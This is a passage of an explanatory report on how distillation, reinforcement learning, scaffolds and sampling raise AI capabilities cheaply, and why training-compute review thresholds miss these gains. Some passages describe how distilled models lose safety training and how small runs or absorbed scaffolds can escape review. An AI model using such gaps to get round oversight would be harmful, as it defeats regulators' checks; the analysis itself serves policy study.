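The $14 leaves out most of the work. The 59,029 pieces of reasoning averaged 3,600 tokens each, for a total of over 200 million tokens, about 45 times as many as the student trained on. The team also trained a comparison model on the full set, which took 394 GPU-hours. It scored 53.3 on AIME, statistically indistinguishable from the score of the model trained on the small set. A model trained on a random thousand examples scored 36.7. The selection of examples seems to have mattered a lot, although with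 30 problems the uncertainty is wide.

Two other findings support the idea that the student learns more from the reasoning than from the answers. Only 53.6% of the thousand solutions were correct, according to another model's grading. And when the team cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their endings, so the student rarely saw how a solution finishes. Its AIME score fell to 30.0, and its own reasoning became three times as long.

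A week later the team repeated the experiment with the same questions and student model, but with reasoning from R1. Scores rose from 50.0 to 56.7 on AIME 2024 and from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME 2025. The training procedure was the same, so the better teacher probably accounts for most of the difference.

Muennighoff and colleagues think pre-training had already given the student the ability to reason, and that fine-tuning "activates it". This would explain why so few examples were enough. It would also mean that the method depends on the student having that ability before fine-tuning.

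### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba tested distillation and reinforcement learning from the same starting point. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage training process, including reinforcement learning, for the largest models and a shorter process for six smaller ones. Alibaba first trained the smaller models on text generated by the larger ones. The smaller models then generated their own answers, and Alibaba trained them to bring their output probabilities closer to those of a teacher model with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

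After the first phase, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. From that point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 using 1,800 GPU-hours. On GPQA Diamond, distillation scored 63.3 and reinforcement learning 61.3.

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result using Tinker, its own training service. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from a public dataset, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times as much including the compute to generate that text. Nobody ran the longer fine-tuning, so the estimate assumes that the model's progress on the first 400,000 examples would have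 continued on the same curve to two million.

The table converts Alibaba's GPU-hours at the usual H100 rate, which is an assumption because the chip type isn't given. The Thinking Machines figure includes the teacher's grading, calculated for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the company used an 8-billion-parameter one.

| Training stage (8-billion-parameter student) | AIME 2024, before and after | GPU-hours | FLOP |
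|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Alibaba | 55.0 → 67.6 | 17,920 | 2.5 × 10²² |
| On-policy distillation, Alibaba | 55.0 → 74.4 | 1,800 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, Thinking Machines | 60 → 70 | Not given | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

The comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the teacher's training. Reinforcement learning had already raised the AIME 2024 score of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model from 70.1 to 85.1. A student distilled from that model benefits from the reinforcement learning without repeating it.

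Another experiment by Thinking Machines Lab compares the compute needed for distillation and reinforcement learning. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. Each step could also use shorter answers and smaller batches, so distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute overall. Training on a single maths problem, with 5,120 attempts over 20 steps, was also enough to bring the student approximately to the teacher's level.

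Discovering an ability can take a much larger experiment than spreading it. A reviewer who examines the 70-step run will see the ability appear, but the later runs that copy it are much smaller and could fall below a review threshold that the first run exceeded.

The same pattern appears in smaller models. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher improved from 11.7% to 30.1% in mathematics over 250 steps, with two-thirds of the gain in the first 50. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised another 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 10 to above 41 within 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25 in the same number of updates.

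The second paper also shows that on-policy distillation can fail. With the standard method, the student's performance on a set of logic puzzles improved at first, then collapsed midway through training, and never quite reached the teacher's level. The new variant worked on the same puzzles, and its 0.6-billion-parameter student ended up scoring higher than its 8-billion-parameter teacher, so a teacher's score does not strictly limit a student's, at least on a narrow task.

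### Where distillation falls short

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) was an early and influential criticism of distillation. According to Thinking Machines Lab's summary, a student model can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. People who judge a model by how its answers read could easily mistake that style and confidence for real ability.

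The later experiments are less open to this objection because they use tests with checkable answers, where a confident tone doesn't improve the score. In a sense the student models are still copying a style, but that style involves working through a problem at length and checking for errors, which does lead to more correct answers. A few thousand solved maths problems won't teach a model much chemistry it doesn't already know, so the 2023 finding may still apply to knowledge even though it no longer applies to reasoning.

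The size of the student matters too, especially with small training sets. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained Qwen models of five sizes on the thousand s1 examples. Their AIME scores were 6.7% at both 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 10% at 7 billion, 23.3% at 14 billion and 36.7% at 32 billion. DeepSeek's students, which had 800 times as many examples, did much better at every size. More data can partly make up for a weak student, but the $14 version seems to need a fairly capable starting model.

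Very small students have trouble even with on-policy training. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 65.6% to 79.2%, measured on its most common answer over several attempts. Students with 0.6 billion parameters stayed at about 40% on the same measure. When these smaller students marked an answer, it was more often correct after distillation, but those trained from one of the starting points also marked an answer less often.

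The gains from distillation can be narrow. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model a score of 70.0 on AIME 2024 and 29.3 on the same exam translated into 55 languages. R1, the teacher model, scored 79.8 and 73.5, a much smaller drop. An obvious explanation is that the maths samples in the student's training data were mainly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student also did badly on creative writing and multilingual instructions compared with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model of the same size.

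Distillation can be broader than this. Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which also learned from larger models, scored 79.3 on the English exam and 73.3 on the translated one. A test of DeepSeek's student models would therefore have been a poor guide to what distillation can transfer with broader data.

Safeguards may not transfer at all unless the developer deliberately tries to transfer them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 had a second stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts marked safe or unsafe, and that DeepSeek documents no such training for the distilled models. The reasoning samples used to train the distilled models also came from a version of R1 that had finished only the first stage, before its main safety training.

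There is some reason to expect that a student model trained without safety data will lose safeguards, although the missing data alone doesn't demonstrate a loss. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With ordinary chat data mixed in, the score fell only to 79%, and on-policy distillation from the original model then raised it to 83%. Refusing dangerous requests is a different behaviour from following instructions, but both come from post-training, and later fine-tuning could weaken either. On-policy distillation could probably restore refusals too, if a developer wanted them back. A reviewer who has cleared the teacher still has to test the student.

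### Counting the teacher's compute

Epoch AI observes that policies typically count only the student's training. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student shows how much the total depends on that choice.

The student's fine-tuning took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating the samples took about 2 × 37 billion active parameters × 4.3 billion tokens, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek also discarded wrong answers, but even if it discarded ten for each one it kept, generating them all would have taken only about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the teacher took far more. *AraReasoner* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1's later training added at most 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The table's figure for the student's own base model is based on the assumption that Alibaba also used 14.8 trillion tokens.

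| What the rule counts | FLOP added | Running total | Illustrative tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ | Runs freely |
| Teacher writing the samples it kept | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | Runs freely |
| Training the teacher | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Logged |
| Pre-training the student's base model (assumed) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Logged |

The full count is about 3,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning alone, but it is below the threshold for outside review. A student model whose teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would be placed directly in the top tier.

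Counting only the compute the teacher uses for generation or grading makes a smaller difference. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher's grading took about as much compute as everything the student did, so including it roughly doubles the total. Generation can take substantial compute in larger projects. Epoch AI estimates that writing synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute.

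The calculation may be impossible when the teacher is closed. Google doesn't publish the training compute of the Gemini model behind s1, so the Stanford-led team couldn't have reported a full total even if a rule required it. The problem is worse when a developer has collected a commercial model's outputs without permission and so has a strong reason not to mention the teacher. A researcher who downloads a public set of reasoning samples uses no teacher compute, although her student model improves just as much.

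Even an accurate compute total would be a poor way to sort student models by capability. If the rule excludes the teacher's compute, the two s1 models have almost the same total, although the one that learned from R1 solved nearly twice as many AIME 2025 problems. If the rule includes the teacher's training, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion- and 32-billion-parameter students both have totals of at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall in the same tier, although they scored 28.9 and 72.6 on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's own tests.

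## Comparisons of one model in different scaffolds

Reinforcement learning and distillation change a model's weights, so there is always a training run to count, though it may be small. A scaffold needs no training run, and the model in it is often one that another company trained and sells access to. Researchers measure what a scaffold adds by running the same model on the same tasks in two different scaffolds. In results published in late 2025 and 2026, the score roughly tripled in some comparisons and barely changed or fell in others.

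### One pass through a task

Suppose the task is to reproduce a result from a scientific paper, given the paper's code and data. A model on its own can only write text about this. A scaffold turns the task into a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, some instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a plan.
2. The model writes a command in an agreed format, for instance to install a missing software package, and the scaffold runs it.
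3. The scaffold adds the output, perhaps an error message, to the conversation and sends everything back. The model reads it and picks its next command.
4. After many rounds, the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, its context window. The scaffold either drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary, a step known as compaction.
5. When the model gives an answer, the scaffold may ask the same model or another copy to check it, and start another attempt if the check fails.
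6. Some scaffolds run the whole job several times and choose one answer by a vote or with a model as judge.

Few scaffolds do all of this. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes four, ranging from simple to complicated. ReAct only repeats steps 2 and 3. OpenAI's Codex is a similar loop with longer instructions and a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search files or plan. In Triframe, METR's own design, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

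None of these steps changes a parameter, so none adds to training compute. The scaffold does use inference compute, but seldom enough to reach the threshold even if a rule counted it. At two operations per parameter per token, a 405-billion-parameter model that processes a million tokens on one task uses about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It could do about 120,000 such tasks before reaching 10²³ FLOP, where the illustrative scheme starts logging. To catch these gains, a reviewer would have to check the model when it gets its tools.

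### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general reasoning. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the problem to ARC Prize's scaffold. The model reasons privately before each move. The scaffold discarded that reasoning, so at every turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games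 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but in September 2026 ARC Prize ran the same kind of comparison itself on GPT-6 Astra, using games that it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model itself writes. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

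Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, maximum for the Standard harness and high for the Provider Adapter. With both at maximum, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Adapter. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra without reasoning on the Adapter beat Astra at full reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. The Standard scores are also erratic. Astra did worse at low effort (17.5%) than with no reasoning, perhaps because so much depends on how good its notes happen to be.

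The Adapter gave Astra no hints about the games and no extra tools for solving them, so memory is the best explanation for the difference. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and already provides it in its own products, so using those products wouldn't add 36 points to what Astra could normally do. But a reviewer who tests the model in a neutral scaffold might greatly underestimate its capabilities.

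The choice of scaffold can also distort comparisons between models. TNW notes that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the new model accounts for 55 points of the apparent 92-point jump.

### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

CORE-Bench, from a team at Princeton, consists of tasks like the one described above, with papers from computer science, social science and medicine. The team first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then showed that the same model did much better in Claude Code. A few days later the team declared the benchmark solved, with a score of 95%.

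Only part of that rise came from the scaffold. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that switching to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% (from 19 to 35 of 45 tasks). Corrected grading added the other 17 points. The automatic grader had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others because the question was ambiguous. One task had also become impossible because its data was no longer online. Kapoor gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, which may have lost points to the same errors. The fair comparison of the scaffolds is therefore 42% to 78%, because the 95% also reflects the corrected grading.

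Claude Code did not help every model:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Kapoor offers two guesses about why Opus 4.5 gained so much. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one, or Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. If Anthropic did, some of the 36 points came from training, and the compute used for that training is already counted for Opus 4.5. An outsider who wrote an equally good scaffold for somebody else's model wouldn't get that part of the gain.

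### Buying a higher score

Johan Land, an independent researcher, took a different approach on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate answers per test grid. GPT-5.2 produces 21 of them, Google's Gemini 3 produces seven and Claude Opus 4.5 produces one. Some candidates come from a text version of the puzzle and some from a picture, and for others the model writes a program that transforms the grid. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, and choose two answers.

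Land's system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle in ARC Prize's official test. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90, and Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6% at $2.40. The system therefore scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at about twenty times the cost. It relies mostly on GPT-5.2 but uses three models, so the comparison doesn't hold the model fixed.

Land also compares the system with a "standalone" Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but he attributes that result in his table to Poetiq, a company that had built a scaffold around Gemini. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports a baseline of 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. Poetiq's result is the clearer evidence about scaffolds, because its scaffold raised a single model's score by 23 points.

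According to data Land published from a run on the public puzzles, his system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Choosing the two most common answers among the same candidates would have solved 120, so the judges added eight grids, or about five percentage points, for 13% of the cost. Most of the system's advantage over a single run of GPT-5.2 must come from the number and variety of its attempts. Land never compared the system with 29 identical attempts by GPT-5.2, so the effects of number and variety can't be separated.

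The official cost is probably higher than the method requires. The public run cost $19.69 per puzzle, or about $2,400 in total, even though 84% of requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and Land thinks the official run had at least as much trouble. One person built the system without training anything, so a rule about training runs would not apply to it.

### Better design or more inference compute

The costs help to separate improvements due to scaffold design from those due to more inference compute. The CORE-Bench costs in the table come from two pages of the Princeton team's leaderboard, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, and exclude discounts for text the model has already processed.

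| Model and test | First result | Result with the other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 42.2% for $169 | 77.8% for $87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's system, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54.0% for $30.57 per puzzle |
| GPT-5.2, then Land's three-model system, ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle | 72.9% for $38.99 per puzzle |

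Astra and Opus 4.5 scored higher for less money, so extra inference compute cannot explain their gains. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses. Land's result came mostly from spending more on inference compute. Poetiq's baseline cost is missing, so it is hard to tell whether extra compute explains its gain.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same distinction in the Princeton team's wider leaderboard, which covers 18 models and several benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, changing from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On other benchmarks, the specialised scaffold raised accuracy only by using many more tokens. They warn that all their comparisons are with one particular general-purpose scaffold, and that the specialised ones may be overfitted to their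 benchmarks. The hundredfold saving may therefore partly reflect an inefficient baseline.

Once someone publishes a better scaffold design, anyone with access to the model can copy it at almost no cost. With a system like Land's, by contrast, the user pays again for every task, which limits how widely a person with little money can use it, and the provider can see the heavy use. But paying $39 instead of $2 is no obstacle for a task that only has to succeed once, and inference compute can substitute for training compute at some rate.

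Solving puzzles and reproducing papers are also very different from the abilities that most worry regulators. A separate Princeton study tested a more relevant ability, measuring how much a few GPU-hours raised a cybersecurity agent's score.

### Where elaborate scaffolds add little

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Critics had suggested that METR's plain scaffolds understated what models could do in products like Claude Code, so METR tested this with two models.

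METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds. To allow for chance, it recalculated the results many times on random resamples of the data. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code beat Opus 4.5 in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 in Codex beat GPT-5 in Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million in case it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed.

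This seems to conflict with CORE-Bench, where the same Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from the same product. The most likely explanation is that the baselines differed. ReAct is a simple loop that doesn't prescribe how the model works, while CORE-Agent had instructions that may have held Opus 4.5 back. Similarly, Land found that the more closely his prompts prescribed how a model should reason, the worse it did on the hardest puzzles. Replacing a bad scaffold with a decent one can therefore produce a very large gain, but a more elaborate scaffold may add nothing beyond that.

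METR's test has limits. METR ran Claude Code and Codex unattended, although both are meant for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. METR also thinks that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could moderately improve both products.

Land expects the advantage of systems like his to shrink as the underlying models improve. If that were generally true, scaffolds would be a temporary problem for review rules. Starace (2026) tested the idea in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds, and then ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor,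 and a team of planner, actor and rater.

The prediction roughly held at the easier level but failed at the harder one. At the easier level, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three Anthropic models, and between 4 and 13 points for the three frontier models. At the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model, had a gap of 14 points, which rose to 28 once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 17 points and GPT-5.5 had a gap of 6.

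These gaps may overstate the effect of scaffolds. Noise alone would almost always produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, so a gap of 4 or 6 points means little. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. And Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than it would be in normal use. Still, 28 points is too large a gap to attribute to noise, and it is about the same size as an older gain that Starace cites, when better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62% on SWE-bench Verified. The evidence so far doesn't show scaffold gains shrinking as models improve, at least on hard tasks.

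### Training a scaffold into a model

A developer can also try to move a scaffold's benefit into a model's weights by distilling from the model in the scaffold to the same model without it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested when this works.

Gai and colleagues' most realistic experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on competition mathematics. In the largest version, the scaffold has the model write 64 separate solutions, merge them in groups of four into 16 new ones, then merge those into four and finally into one, which takes 85 calls to the model. Accuracy was 43.6%, compared with about 31% for a single attempt. They then kept the transcripts that ended in a correct answer and trained a copy of the same model to write out the whole process in one go.

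The student recovered most of the gain when the trees of calls were small. As the trees grew, the scaffold kept improving, but the students levelled off near 36% and then collapsed when the trees got deeper. Giving the fine-tuning method more parameters to adjust added only 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion parameters matched and then passed the scaffolded teacher, but a model that size is presumably better at mathematics to begin with, so not all of its score comes from the transcripts.

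Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a student of the same size might not match the scaffolded model. One example is a map of N towns joined by one-way roads, where the problem is to decide whether any route leads from one town to another. Checking whether a single road exists takes only a lookup. A scaffold can give the model these lookups one at a time, keep a list of the towns reached so far, and solve the problem in at most N² calls. A student without the scaffold has to decide from the whole map at once.

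Their theorem states that no student with a fixed number of layers and a short chain of reasoning can do this correctly for every map. Such a student can solve only the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, a class called TC⁰. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, so if such a student could solve it, all of NL would be inside TC⁰. The theorem therefore assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

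The theorem covers only short reasoning, whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so a problem a thousand times larger gets only about ten more steps, multiplied by some constant. Modern reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and the theorem doesn't rule out that they could do the scaffold's work themselves. In another of the team's experiments, on arithmetic expressions that take 20 steps to evaluate, a model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well without the scaffold as with it. Reinforcement learning like that used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero also lengthens a model's reasoning, so it may provide some of what scaffolds used to.

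A result on a stronger model fits that idea. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained heavily, including by reinforcement learning, to write mathematical proofs. Scaffolds of up to seven calls did not clearly improve its performance. A tree of 40 calls did, but its transcript would have been more than five times as long as the context window the team considered for training.

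When absorption works, the training takes very little compute. The Qwen student learned from a pool of 1,500 problems. Even if each transcript ran to 100,000 tokens, a single pass over them would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer could run an expensive scaffold once and train a model on its output. The model would keep part of the gain in every later use, and a reviewer would have no scaffold to inspect.

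## Tests of whether the gain is a new ability

A model could already do anything it does in a scaffold, given the right tools. It is harder to tell whether a few thousand GPU-hours of post-training gave a model a new ability or brought out one that it gained in pre-training but seldom used.

A reviewer could find an ability the base model already had by examining that model thoroughly, but would have to examine the small training runs to find one that training created.

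### Scores over many attempts

The usual way to look for a hidden ability is to give the base model many tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Researchers don't know p, so they collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

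**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Training can improve a model's pass@1 score while lowering its pass@256 score. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on problem A to 90% but lowers it to zero on problem B.

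| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training raised the model's pass@1 score more than twentyfold, but the base model overtakes the trained one at 35 attempts. At pass@256, the trained model solves one fewer problem than the base model, so by that measure training added no new ability.

### Base models that catch up

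Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Other teams had trained most of these models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and usually passed them.

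They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed. On an easier test, the 150-step model's pass@256 was slightly higher than the base model's (97.2 against 96.2). Yue and colleagues emphasise the loss in the range of problems the model can solve, but this came mainly from the later steps, so short runs may avoid most of it.

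On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. The trained model also solved 20 problems in a batch of programming problems, and the base model had solved all but one of those.

The base model may have reached some correct answers by luck. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had solved seven of these, but only rarely. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. Programming results show the same pattern, and code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

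*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) came to a slightly softer conclusion. After reinforcement learning, models had verified successes on some questions they had not solved before, but no longer had any on a larger number that they had solved before.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. A reviewer who gave the base model hundreds of attempts would still underestimate what it could do after learning from a stronger teacher.

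### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the reward may not need to be very informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

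Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the cap that GRPO places on each update. Suppose the cap stops rewarding changes of more than 20% in a token's probability. For a token already at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which is impossible to reach. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and random updates reach both. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen, this included reasoning by writing code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, often gained nothing from the same training.

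### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

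Part of the gain also came from a low starting score. Putting the questions into Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's score, and training mostly restored it to the level the model reached without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers with standardised results. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat showing the base model a few worked examples, which requires no training.

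For a clean test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of five or ten steps. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made it collapse. The model trained with correct rewards also beat the best of 16 attempts by the base model, which they describe as passing the base model's limit. That claim is too strong, because base models in the pass@k experiments often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained models.

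The explanation for the random-reward result is still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) addresses the worry about leaked training problems by noting that its own don't appear in the sources Qwen lists, but the test problems could still have leaked. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though Llama almost never reasons in code. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) doesn't settle whether the cause is the cap, leaked tests or the strength of the starting model, but notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanish on AIME 2025.

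AIME 2024 is a doubtful test for any model built on Qwen2.5. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025. VibeThinker started from a smaller model in the same family, so memorization may partly explain its score of 80.3 on AIME 2024, but it is less likely to explain its 74.4 on AIME 2025.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training a model on coin-toss rewards, which contain no information about correctness, to see how much performance the training brings out. In one experiment the "questions" were strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. A reviewer could use this kind of training to look for dormant abilities without having any correct answers.

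### Better sampling without training

If the ability is already in the base model, a better way of sampling its answers might improve results as much as training does. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports a method whose single-answer results are on a par with reinforcement learning. The method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, which favours the likelier ones. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to calculate this exactly, so the algorithm approximates it. It writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites parts of it, and tends to keep the rewrites to which the base model assigns a higher probability.

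This takes much more inference compute than an ordinary answer, though the amount needed is falling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made it up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting only where the model was uncertain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 75.8% on MATH-500 without further training. The score is hard to interpret with this model and test, because any memorised answers would have high probabilities and the method would favour them.

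*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later found much smaller gains. The method added between 2.35 and 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. On AIME 2025 it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3%. Sampling can recover part of the gain from training but, on this evidence, not most of it.

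### Longer training and invented tasks

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. Nvidia's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project claimed that much longer training lets a model solve problems its base model could not, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open. A later paper on prolonged training, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), reports average improvements of 15.7% in mathematics and 25.9% on GPQA Diamond over the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that DeepScaleR also started from. Those results are pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, so they can't show whether the starting model would have caught up if given more attempts.

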